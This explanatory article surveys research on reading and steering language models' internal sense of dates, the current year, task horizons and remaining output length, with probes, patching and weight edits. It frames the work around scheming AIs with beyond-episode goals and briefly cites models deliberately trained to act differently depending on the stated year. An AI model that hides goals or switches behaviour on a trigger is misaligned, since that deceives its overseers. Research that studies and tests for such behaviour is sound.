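# Probing and steering a language model's sense of date and remaining time while it pursues a goal

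## What does it mean to read or change a model's sense of time?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Before each piece, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to compute how likely every possible next piece is. Researchers have recorded these activations and found information about time in them, such as the year of an event in the text, how far ahead a plan reaches, and roughly how much of an answer is still to come. Simple linear formulas can extract some of this information. Adding numbers to the activations sometimes changes what the model writes next.

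A model's sense of time matters for AI safety because it bears on the model's goals. A model trained with reinforcement learning on finite tasks may learn a goal that ends with the task or one that extends beyond it, and its behaviour during the task can look the same in both cases.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines an episode as the span of time over which training directly pressures a model to care about the consequences of an action. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no episode can be longer than six months, because no update to the model depended on anything that happened later. An episode can be far shorter, and it may differ from what engineers call an episode, such as one game of chess. A beyond-episode goal includes consequences after the episode ends. Carlsmith imagines a model that earns reward for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It might learn to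 maximise coins over those ten minutes or over all time, and both goals can earn the same reward.

Short-range and long-range goals lead to different behaviour when a model can give up something now for more later. Carlsmith describes a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them on a letter urging the world to solve it within the century. Training would penalise that, so it discourages long-range goals when they reduce reward. When no such trade-off arises, reward doesn't determine which kind of goal the model learns.

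Goals also differ in which results they count. A deadline-bounded goal counts only results up to some moment D, while a timeless goal counts results whenever they occur. This differs slightly from Carlsmith's distinction, since a goal of collecting coins until New Year has a deadline but is also a beyond-episode goal for a model trained in ten-minute episodes. Suppose a model can choose one coin now or three coins in five minutes, and the coins arrive whether or not it is still running. If D is ten minutes away, both goals favour waiting. If D is two minutes away, the timeless goal still favours waiting, but the bounded goal favours the single coin. A researcher who could change only the model's estimate of the remaining time could therefore test for a deadline by checking whether the model's choice changes. No published experiment appears to have done this to an agent in the middle of a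 task. The closest known case is a family of models that researchers deliberately trained to change their behaviour depending on the stated year.

### Five things "time" can mean

Suppose someone asks an agent, meaning a language model that can run programs and use other tools, to spend one hour drafting a fifty-year maintenance plan for a bridge that opened in 1932. At least five quantities are in play:

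- The date of something mentioned, here 1932.
- The year the model takes to be the present. Models learn from text that stops at some cutoff, so this may lag behind the calendar. There are two ways to measure it, as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, explain. The associative current year comes from grammar: after "In 1960 there" a model expects "was", and for some later year the present or future tense becomes more likely than the past. The declarative current year is the year the model gives when someone asks.
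- The time horizon of the task, here fifty years. This is the future moment up to which the consequences of a choice count. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, vary it by changing one phrase, so that a household should put money into savings "this afternoon" or "in five years".
- The remaining length of the output. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, write it as r = T − t, where T is the length of the whole response and t is how much of it the model has produced.
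- The clock time left, which is one hour minus whatever has passed.

These can vary independently. An agent that calls a sleep command can use up an hour while writing almost nothing, and a model can finish a plan for the next century in two sentences. Clock time also differs in kind from the rest. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *AgentTime* that a language model has no internal clock and has to infer time from context. When they removed time cues from the record of a finished task, agents' estimates of how long the task had taken got much worse.

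The deadline for a model's goal may not be measured in hours. Carlsmith notes that during training the natural units for a model may be steps in a simulated environment, pieces of text, or forward passes (single runs of the text through the network). An assistant trained with a budget of 100 clicks might learn a limit of 100 clicks. Changing such a model's sense of the current year would probably not change that limit.

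### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The OLMo2 models in the study by van Adrichem and colleagues split "2002" into "200" and "2". For each token, the model keeps a vector h, an ordered list of numbers, and updates it at every layer. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds these results to the existing vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in several of the time experiments, h has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

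Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector at token t therefore contains only what the model can predict about later text, so a remaining length read from it is a forecast.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the entries of h:

ŷ = w·h + b

Here ŷ is the reading, for instance a year, w is a list of weights with one weight per entry of h, and b is a constant. To train a probe for years, a researcher runs the model on many sentences whose year is known, records h for each, and looks for weights that bring the readings close to the true years y. Ridge regression is a standard way to do it. It picks the w and b that minimise

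Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The sum is the total squared error over all the sentences. The term λ‖w‖² penalises large weights, and the researcher chooses λ to set how heavily. Without the penalty, 4,096 weights could usually fit the years of only 2,000 training sentences perfectly, mostly by fitting noise. The fit is therefore judged by its error on sentences held back from training. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

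If the label is a category, such as short or long horizon, the probe produces one score per category. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write these scores as Wh + b, where W is a table of weights with one row per category. Subtracting the "short" row from the "long" row gives a direction in activation space along which the horizon grows. Gupta and Shenk obtain a temporal direction from their probes this way.

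One reason to restrict the probe to a weighted sum is that a weak probe is easier to interpret. Merzouk and colleagues argue that a single linear layer cannot work out a complicated answer from scattered hints, so if the probe succeeds, the information was already there in simple form. Another reason is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that h is a sum of vectors, one for each concept that the text brings up. A probe then picks out the contribution of one concept. Zhang and McCoy think this hypothesis is too simple as it stands, because a plain sum loses order, so the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would have the same representation. Likewise, if a bridge opened in 1932 and closed in 1971, a plain sum of concepts contains both years and both events but not which year belongs to which event. Zhang and McCoy propose binding each item to its role before adding, and they show that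 linear probes still work on vectors of that form.

A failed linear probe, for its part, shows only that the information is not available in linear form at that layer and token.

### Steering

Steering changes h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v sets the direction of the change, and the number α sets its strength. The experimenter also chooses which layer and tokens to change. There are several ways to choose v. Turner and colleagues run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of activations from the other. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90% of the completions from GPT-2-XL, a small older model, contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, take the average activation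 over texts with the wanted property and subtract the average over general training text. A third way is to use the weights w of a trained probe. Merzouk and colleagues steer output length this way, scaling the weights to unit length so that v = w/‖w‖.

A toy example shows how a probe's weights become a steering vector. Let h have two entries, with w = (3, 4) and b = 0. An activation of h = (400, 200) gives a reading of 3 × 400 + 4 × 200 = 2000. To raise the reading by 10 years with the smallest possible change to h, add a vector that points along w:

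10w/‖w‖² = 10 × (3, 4)/25 = (1.2, 1.6)

The new activation is (401.2, 201.6), and the reading is 1203.6 + 806.4 = 2010. In the steering formula, v is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 2. Adding (0, 2.5) also raises the reading by 10, but it moves h by 2.5 instead of 2, and so risks disturbing more of the other information h encodes. Adding any multiple of (4, −3) doesn't change the reading, since 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, although it might strongly affect the model.

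The probe's reading went from 2000 to 2010 by arithmetic, and would have done so even if the probe had been trained on pure noise. Only an experiment can show whether the model now writes as if the year were 2010.

The right direction may also depend on the token. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that one model's activations order time horizons from seconds to very distant times at every prompt position examined, but the direction of that ordering rotates between positions. Along the main axis of variation, short horizons lie at the negative end at some positions and at the positive end at others. A vector fitted at one token might therefore have no effect at another, or the opposite effect.

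### Decodable and used

Information in a model is decodable if a probe can read it, and used if changing it changes what the model does. For example, given the prompt "The bridge opened in 1932. What is 17 plus 5?", a probe may well recover 1932 from the activations at the end of the question, even though the model doesn't need the year to answer 22.

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise, so before asking whether the model uses a property, one has to check that the probe found it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word type a random label that only the probe itself could learn, then compared the probe's accuracy on this control task with its accuracy on the real one. The difference is the probe's selectivity. When selectivity is low, we can't tell from high accuracy whether the probe picked up the intended property (*Understanding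 AI from the Inside*, 2026).

The simplest version of the check is to shuffle the real labels among the examples and retrain the probe. Gupta and Shenk's probes distinguished short horizons from long ones with a peak accuracy of about 99% in all seven of their models. With shuffled labels, they scored between 49% and 51%, no better than guessing. Merzouk and colleagues' probe predicted the remaining length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to grade-school maths problems with an average error of 34.5 tokens. Shuffling the labels raised the error to 66.5, hardly better than the 70.2 that comes from guessing the same number every time.

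Both results rule out memorisation, but the probe could still be detecting a simpler feature that correlates with the label. A probe trained to separate "this afternoon" from "in a decade" could detect only the phrase and still pass the shuffling test easily. Gupta and Shenk therefore built a second set of sentences without time words, in which a household is either "covering seasonal utility costs" or "developing a tax-optimized estate plan". Accuracy stayed at about 99%, but it peaked at a deeper layer in every model, which fits the idea that the network must first infer the time horizon.

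Remaining length is correlated with position, because less text is left the further along the text is. Shuffling labels only among activations from the same position can control for this, since a probe that merely infers position then does as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether a model will succeed, and all 50 of its main probes did better on the real labels.

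None of this shows use. For that, someone has to change the activation and watch the output. Steering is one such causal intervention. Another is patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Van Adrichem and colleagues run the model on two prompts with different years, copy across a single direction of the activation, and check whether the verb changes tense to match. As controls they repeat the search for such a direction in a network with random weights and try randomly chosen directions in the trained one, and neither works. Gupta and Shenk do something similar for the horizon:

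h′ = h_short + (d·h_long − d·h_short) d

Here d is a vector of length one that points from the average short-horizon activation to the average long-horizon one. This is steering with v = d, except that α comes from a real long-horizon run, so it is better evidence than adding a vector of arbitrary size, which can push h to values the model never produces on its own. The steering by Merzouk and colleagues shows that a direction can control length, but they say it does not show that the model uses the estimate when it isn't steered. They also did not compare their results with steering along a random direction.

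A probe can accurately read the time horizon from activations that have little effect on the model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the horizon probe was as accurate as in any other model, but Gupta and Shenk's patch along d had almost no effect on the output, at least ten thousand times less than in their other six models. They suspect that this model encodes the horizon along another direction or that the run had a fault, and they do not rely on the result. Their comparison of attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention within a layer, is stronger evidence. They ranked every head by how well a probe could read the horizon from it, and again by how much patching it degraded the output. For sentences with explicit time phrases, the two top-ten lists shared no heads in six of the seven models and only one in the seventh. Probe accuracy may well be a poor guide to where to intervene.

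If a model behaves the same after researchers delete a direction, it may still need the information that direction carried, because the network may also hold that information in another direction, where a newly trained probe would find it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that ablation (deletion) of a single direction "is not a necessity test".

Evidence that a model uses a time estimate for one behavior doesn't show that it uses the estimate for others. If adding a vector makes answers longer, the vector's direction affects when the model stops writing. The model may or may not use the same estimate to choose between one coin now and three coins later.

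## Can dates be read from a model's activations?

Much of the work on dates inside language models goes back to Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, who tried to read dates from names alone. They compiled three lists. One has 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with their years of death. Another has 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 with their release dates, and includes the creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It". The last has 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. (They also made three lists of places, to look for maps.)

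They fed each name or headline to a model, usually with no other text, and recorded the residual stream at its last token in every layer. Only that token's vector can draw on the whole name or headline. They trained ridge probes on these vectors to predict the date. Their main models were the three sizes of Llama-2, an older family of open models from Meta, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

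They scored each probe on names it had not seen:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true date, ŷᵢ is the probe's reading and ȳ is the average date. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect readings score 1. The scores below are from 60% of the way through the layers. The number before each slash is for the linear probe, and the number after it is for a small neural network, which can also fit curved relationships.

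| Model | Deaths of historical figures | Releases of songs, films and books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.785 / 0.775 | 0.788 / 0.746 | 0.564 / 0.467 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.804 / 0.818 | 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.645 / 0.656 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.835 / 0.839 | 0.885 / 0.884 | 0.746 / 0.739 |

The neural network never scored more than 0.014 above the linear probe, so most of the date information that either could find is linear. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. They were lower in Pythia, another open model family, probably because it was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion.

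An R² of 0.8 can correspond to very different errors in years, because the lists cover such different spans of time. If the headlines were spread evenly over their eleven years, an R² of 0.746 would correspond to a typical error of about 1.6 years. The errors are much larger for historical figures. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the probe on Llama-2-7B, and half of the probe's estimates were off by more than 95 years.

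Asking the model for the date made little difference to the probe's scores. The activations at the end of a song title encode its release date even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores, as did writing the name in capitals. The probe scored higher on headlines when it used the activations at the full stop after the headline.

A probe can score well even if the model has no timeline. If the model only recorded which century a person belongs to, as thirty unrelated yes-or-no features, the probe could learn a date for each feature and produce a timeline that the model doesn't have. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld a whole century of figures from the probe's training, or a decade of artworks, or a year of headlines. For each item tested, they measured the share of other items whose predicted dates were closer to its true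 date than its own predicted date was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. In the 70B model, withholding these periods raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119 for figures, from 0.105 to 0.122 for artworks and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. Withholding a type of artwork, such as films, raised it more, from 0.159 to 0.271, although the probe still put the works in roughly the right order.

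They also looked for single neurons, the units of the feedforward networks, whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They gave the model a prompt stating that a famous work "was written in 19", set that neuron's activation to a series of values and observed the model's prediction for the next digit, which gives the decade. The prediction changed for all three works they tried: a song, a film and a book.

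Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of such neurons very strong evidence that the model uses what it has learned about time. But three prompts are limited evidence, and the results of their other experiment with this neuron are less clear. They set the neuron to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles, then listed the ten places where its predictions worsened most. Only two were digits of a year, while seven were words in titles, mostly of albums and songs, so the neuron may be as relevant to pop music as to dates.

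### Marcus's objection

The first version of the paper said that language models learn "literal world models". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, accepted the results but rejected this conclusion, arguing that something can correlate with space or time without representing it. The probe's map put some North American cities in the Atlantic. Researchers had also recovered rough geography from word statistics as early as 2009, without a large language model. Marcus's co-author Ernest Davis proposed asking the model how far a misplaced city is from a correctly placed one, to test whether its answer would match the misplaced position. Davis bet that it would not. The later version of the paper claims only "basic ingredients of a world model".

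Marcus and Davis wrote about maps, but their argument applies equally to timelines. They claim that word statistics would be enough to produce these results and that the model doesn't use the positions the probe finds, and both claims can be checked.

Barenholtz tested the claim about word statistics on the original list of historical figures. He replaced the model's activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. He represented each name as the average of its words' vectors. Probes on these averages predicted the year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.78 for probes on Llama-2-7B's activations.

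Part of the gap comes from names that many people share. Static vectors trained on links between Wikipedia articles, with one vector per person instead of per word, reached 0.80. Llama-2-7B scored 0.82 on the same people, a difference too small to be reliable. The comparison somewhat favors the static vectors, because each is already tied to a specific person, while Llama-2 has to infer the person from the name.

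The probes mostly recover the century. Knowing only each person's century would give an R² of almost exactly 1, because the list covers nearly three millennia. Within a century, the correlation between the readings from Llama-2-7B and the true dates was 0.12. Barenholtz also ran a harder version of the withholding test, because a probe that misses only one century still trains on the centuries on either side. He split the list into five blocks of equal size and withheld each in turn, and R² for Llama-2-7B fell to 0.19. Half of the readings for people who died before 1151 were off by more than 509 years. The static word vectors scored below zero on this test.

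Marcus was largely right about death years in Llama-2-7B. Release dates are harder to explain away, because everything on that list came out within 70 years and sorting by century can't produce an R² of 0.79. Sorting by decade might account for much of that score, though, and Barenholtz did not test his word vectors on the list. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026), which studies models that turn a whole text into one vector, also found that items fall into order much better over long periods than over short ones.

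### Does the model use these dates?

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, searched for directions in activation space that correlate with the birth year a model states. Asked when the philosopher Karl Popper was born, Llama-2-13B correctly answers 1902. As they pushed the activations further along one of these directions, the answer moved to 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012. Pushing the other way lowered it to 1880. Across 100 people not used to find the direction, the size of the push and the stated year had an average rank correlation of 0.84.

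Editing the birth year also changed the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. That could be sensible, since people born later usually die later. But edits aimed at one property, such as birth year or a town's population, also shifted unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others, compared with 0.65 and 0.53 in the 7B model. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that some of these directions encode a general scale from small to large, which the model converts into years or inhabitants depending on the question.

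How a researcher trains a probe also affects whether its direction works for steering. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) had Llama-2-7B complete sentences of the form "was born in 19" for 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They copied the activation along a probe's direction from one person to another and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match the first person's. With a ridge probe, the typical gap between the two decades shrank from 37 years without intervention to 27. With a probe trained without the ridge penalty, the gap stayed at 37.

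The reason lies in the formula for the weights. Take directions along which the activations vary independently of one another (their principal components). The probe's weight on each one is

w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the activation along that direction and the birth year, s² is the variance of the activation, λ is the ridge penalty and n is the number of people. Suppose one direction really carries the birth year, with s² = 1 and c = 0.5. Another barely varies, with s² = 0.0001, and has a covariance of 0.0001 by pure chance, which is about what to expect with 8,000 people. Without a penalty the weights are 0.5 and 1, so the probe points mostly along noise. With the penalty that worked best for steering, λ/n is 1.25, and the weights become 0.22 and 0.00008.

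Testing a probe on new data doesn't always reveal that it steers badly. It did in Llama-2-7B, where the unpenalised probe did badly on names it hadn't seen. But in a small network trained on artificial sequences, Emneby and colleagues found that the unpenalised probe predicted new data about ten times better than the ridge probe, yet steering with it did almost nothing. They recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on the model's output. Gurnee and Tegmark chose theirs by predictive accuracy, so their directions may not be the best for steering.

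*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) fits a curve, rather than a straight line, to release dates from 1950 to 2020 in the activations of Llama-2-7B. Modell then added the vector for a target year at the last token of each title, using 1,400 songs, films and books. This made the model more likely to complete a sentence about the release date with a year close to the target, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the target year.

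The effect also depended on the layer, peaking at layers 8 and 14 of 32, dropping sharply after layer 15 and disappearing by layer 20. Probes could still decode the date from the same title token in later layers such as layer 25, even though changing it there had no effect. Presumably, attention had already copied the date to later tokens by then.

Some directions therefore affect the dates a model gives, which answers part of Marcus's complaint. In all three studies, the model had to give only the edited date or another number about the same thing, so none of them ran Davis's test. Heinzerling and Inui leave open whether a model's answer to "Who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper?" depends on where the two men lie along the birth-year direction. A model pursuing a goal with a deadline would have to use dates in this way, comparing a date with something else and choosing accordingly.

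### The distance between two years

A year can also appear in the text as digits. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) fits linear readouts to written dates between 1990 and 2024 in five languages and three formats. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, looked at how models relate one written year to another. They had 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, a million ratings per model, and compared the ratings with three measures of distance:

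- The logarithmic distance, |log i − log j|, treats years as ordinary numbers. Ten years make slightly less difference the larger the numbers are.
- The edit distance counts the characters that have to change to turn one year into the other. It is 1 for 1950 and 1960 but 4 for 1999 and 2000.
- The reference distance measures both years from a fixed year R. For two years on the same side of R it is |log|R − i| − log|R − j||, and for years on opposite sides the logarithms are added.

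The reference distance across a decade gets smaller the further the decade is from the present, much as decades seem to shrink in human memory. With R = 2025, the distance between 2010 and 2020 is log 15 − log 5, or about 1.10, while the distance between 1950 and 1960 is log 75 − log 65, or about 0.14.

Li and colleagues report that the reference distance predicts the ratings best in most models, but their results show this in only six of the twelve. One of the six is Llama-3.1-70B, where the reference distance had an R² of 0.58, compared with 0.49 for the logarithmic distance and 0.44 for the edit distance. In the two smallest Llama models, none of the measures predicted the ratings. As a control, they had the models rate the same values as plain numbers, and the logarithmic distance predicted those ratings best in nine models. In GPT-4o, however, the reference distance was the best predictor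 for numbers too, with an R² of 0.65, compared with 0.54 for years. Perhaps GPT-4o treats four-digit numbers in this range as years even when the prompt presents them as plain numbers.

The researchers set R to 2025 for every model rather than estimating it from the fit. Separately, they looked for the point where neighbouring years got the lowest similarity ratings. Five models gave a reasonably clear answer, and their respective years were 2010, 2011, 2012, 2020 and 2024. A compression around the recent past seems real in several large models, but the exact year is uncertain.

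They then trained linear probes at each layer to predict each of the three distances from the residual stream during the rating task. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the logarithmic distance became readable in the early layers. The reference distance became readable in the middle layers and peaked late, as the logarithmic distance faded. In the larger Llama models, the reference distance also became easier to read with depth, but it only became as readable as the logarithmic distance, and both remained readable in the final layers. The edit distance became easier to read in the late layers of several large models. A model thus seems to handle a year first as a quantity and only later as a point in time relative to a recent year.

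Word statistics may also explain much of this. Li and colleagues took vectors for the same thousand years from three text-embedding models, without asking the models to make any judgments. The reference distance fitted the vectors best in two of the three models. Years in the far future were especially close together, probably because little text distinguishes 2410 from 2430. The evidence is also all correlational.

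### When the model learned a fact

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found that a model's activations contain information about when it learned a fact. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a meaningless alias such as "sjdhf". They divided the aliases into six groups and fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on one group after another, with five passes through each. The groups were otherwise alike. For example, a person born in the first century BC could be in any of them, so neither the alias nor the facts indicated when the model had learned them.

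The researchers then asked the model what each alias stood for, a question not used in the fine-tuning, and averaged the activations over each group. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. Four runs with different aliases gave nearly parallel lines. A linear probe could tell first-group aliases from sixth-group ones with over 90% accuracy, including aliases it had not been trained on. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate, especially the early ones.

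Accuracy was at chance (50%) when the probe's labels were shuffled, or when the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy was about 85%.

The direction mostly tracks how recently the model saw the material. Training again on an old group moved its average to the recent end of the line. The amount of training also matters, since fifteen passes through a group instead of five pushed its average further toward that end. Recency can't explain why a probe could still separate the first group from the sixth with 63% accuracy after 30 further passes through all six groups mixed together. By then the model had seen every group equally recently.

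The probe might instead detect the model's familiarity or confidence. Most of the signal remained after Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced the groups on the size and spread of the activations and on several measures of confidence. But a direction that separates aliases the model has seen from ones it has never seen also orders the six groups correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that both it and the probe may reflect some form of confidence.

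A model can learn to report this information. After a two-stage version of the experiment, the researchers trained the model to name the stage in which an alias had appeared. It was right for 79.8% of the aliases left out of that extra training. They did not establish whether a model ever uses the information without such training.

### Which date a probe reads

The year a model takes to be the present is separate from the years it associates with facts, such as when a person died. A good probe for death years should return something near 1996 for the name Carl Sagan, whether the prompt is a letter from 1990 or a news report from 2026. Steering along that probe's direction might change the death year the model gives for Sagan, but it would probably not change how much time the model acts as if it has left.

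The reference year in Li and colleagues' ratings comes closest to a sense of the present. But it describes how a model compares years, and it may reflect which years people write about more than what the model takes today's date to be. The training-order direction contains no calendar dates. A model could in principle combine it with the dates of the events it learned last to estimate when its training data ends, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test this.

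## Does a model hold one belief about the current year, and can it be changed?

A language model can state one year when asked for the date and imply a different one through its choice of verbs. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured both in the same models. In fully trained assistants the two years nearly agree, as they would if the model held a single belief. But the two behaviors arise at different stages of training, and most methods that change one don't change the other.

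### The year implied by grammar

To find the associative current year, van Adrichem and colleagues give a model the words "In [year] there" for every year from 1950 to 2050 and record which verb it expects next. "Was" and "were" count as past. "Is", "are" and "will" count together as present or future, because English often uses the present tense for planned events, as in "there is an election next year". The associative current year is the earliest year y for which

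P(is, are or will | y) > P(was or were | y)

The experiment used 13 base models, which were trained to continue general text but not to act as assistants. In a second version of the prompt, a month follows the year.

| Models | End of training data | Implied year | Implied month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, Pythia-1.4B | September 2020 | 2020 | January 2021 |
| Pythia-6.9B | September 2020 | 2019 | July 2020 |
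| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
| GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | 2019 | November 2020 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 |
| OLMo-7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 | January 2023 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 |

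On average, the implied year is 0.85 years from the year the training data ends, and the implied month is about nine months off. An earlier method, which looks for the month whose versions of a set of documents the model predicts best, is off by 2.71 years on the same models. Eight of the 13 models place the present one or two years too early. The wording can change the estimate a lot. For OLMo2-7B, adding a month moves it from 2024 to 2029.

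The associative year follows the statistics of the training text. The OLMo2 models were trained first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, selected one, and both are public. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted which verbs follow the exact words "In [year] there" in samples of each. The counts alone imply a present of 2020 in the first collection and 2024 in the second. The associative year of OLMo2-1B moved from 2021 to 2023 between the two stages, and that of OLMo2-7B from 2022 to 2024. A model can do this just by learning which tense usually follows each year, without any idea of "now".

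The models' factual answers imply a much less consistent current year. The researchers asked the OLMo2 models for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host of the Summer Olympics or the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The base models gave the answer that was correct in 2023 only 4% of the time. They gave an older answer 81% of the time and made one up in the remaining cases. After training as assistants, the models declined to answer more than half of the questions and were up to date on 25%. So a model whose verb tenses imply that it is 2023 may still name an Olympic host from years earlier.

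### The year a model states

The declarative current year is the average of a model's answers to ten prompts. Assistant models answer requests such as "As of today, what is the year?", and base models complete sentences such as "Today, the year is".

Base models are bad at stating the current year. After pre-training, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the model gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6%. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example requests with good answers, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with an average probability of 60%.

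Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer questions, but it also shows the model more text with years in it. To separate the two effects, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-1B again after removing every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, about a quarter of the data. This model consistently answered 2021, with a probability of 19%. They also fine-tuned models on data with every four-digit number shifted by a constant, such as 200. The year these models gave shifted by the same amount, to within a year. Learning to answer questions seems to make the answers consistent, while the years in the fine-tuning data largely determine which year the model gives.

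### A direction for the year in a sentence

Van Adrichem and colleagues then looked inside OLMo2-7B for the information that determines the tense. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction d in activation space to carry a chosen piece of information from one prompt to another. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "In 2150, there", and save the activation at one token and layer.
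2. Run it on a base prompt, such as "In 1960, there". At the same token and layer, replace the part of the activation that lies along d with the source prompt's, by the same formula as in Gupta and Shenk's patching.
3. Check whether the model now expects the source prompt's tense, here "will" instead of "was".
4. Adjust d so that more of these swaps succeed, and repeat over 20,480 pairs of prompts with years between 1000 and 4000.
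5. Test the finished direction on 1,024 new pairs.

They repeated the search for every token and a range of layers. Swaps succeeded at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22 of 32. Random control directions scored 14%, exactly the share of pairs in which both prompts call for the same tense.

The direction seems to carry slightly different information at different layers. The researchers took activations from sums such as "100 + 200 + 1876 is" and swapped them into sentences about years. At layer 4, the model then always used the tense that would fit the number if it were a year, but by layer 20 it did so only 35% of the time. The early layers apparently encode the size of any four-digit number, and later ones are more specific to dates.

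This direction carries information about the year in the sentence, not the model's sense of the present. As a simplification, suppose the model compares a stated year y with a present year c and uses the past tense when y is smaller. The swap replaces y but does not change c, which is a property of the weights that link years to verbs. For tense, moving c ten years later would have the same effect as making every stated year look ten years earlier. One could try the latter by steering at every year in the text, but van Adrichem and colleagues did not.

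Prompts that ask for the date contain no year to swap, so the researchers used knockouts, which set the output of attention or of the feedforward networks to zero in five consecutive layers at one token. They measured how this changed the probability of "202", the token that begins every year of this decade. The prompts were "What is the current year?", "What is the date today?", "Current year:" and "Date today:", each tested with ten different sets of examples in front.

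The results were similar within each set of ten, but different tokens and layers mattered for each of the four prompts. The first token often had the largest effect, even when it had nothing to do with time. Models tend to attend heavily to the first token whatever it is, so knocking it out probably disrupts much more than the date. On the tense task, the same method consistently showed that the early layers mattered at the year's tokens and the later layers at the final token.

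The two kinds of answer therefore seem to take different routes through the network. The evidence that the stated year has no stable route of its own is weaker, because knockouts are crude and "202" stands for a whole decade. The model could represent the stated year consistently without this experiment detecting it.

### Trying to move both years

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried several ways to change the two years in versions of OLMo2-1B. They put "The current year is [target]" in the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. They also used the models fine-tuned on shifted years. Finally, they edited the weights directly. They used ROME, which changes a single fact, on the sentence "The current year is", and MEMIT, which changes many associations at once, on the links between years and verb tenses.

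The table shows the results for eight target years. In each cell the stated year comes first and the year implied by tense second.

| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit of stated year | Edit of tense links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
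| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

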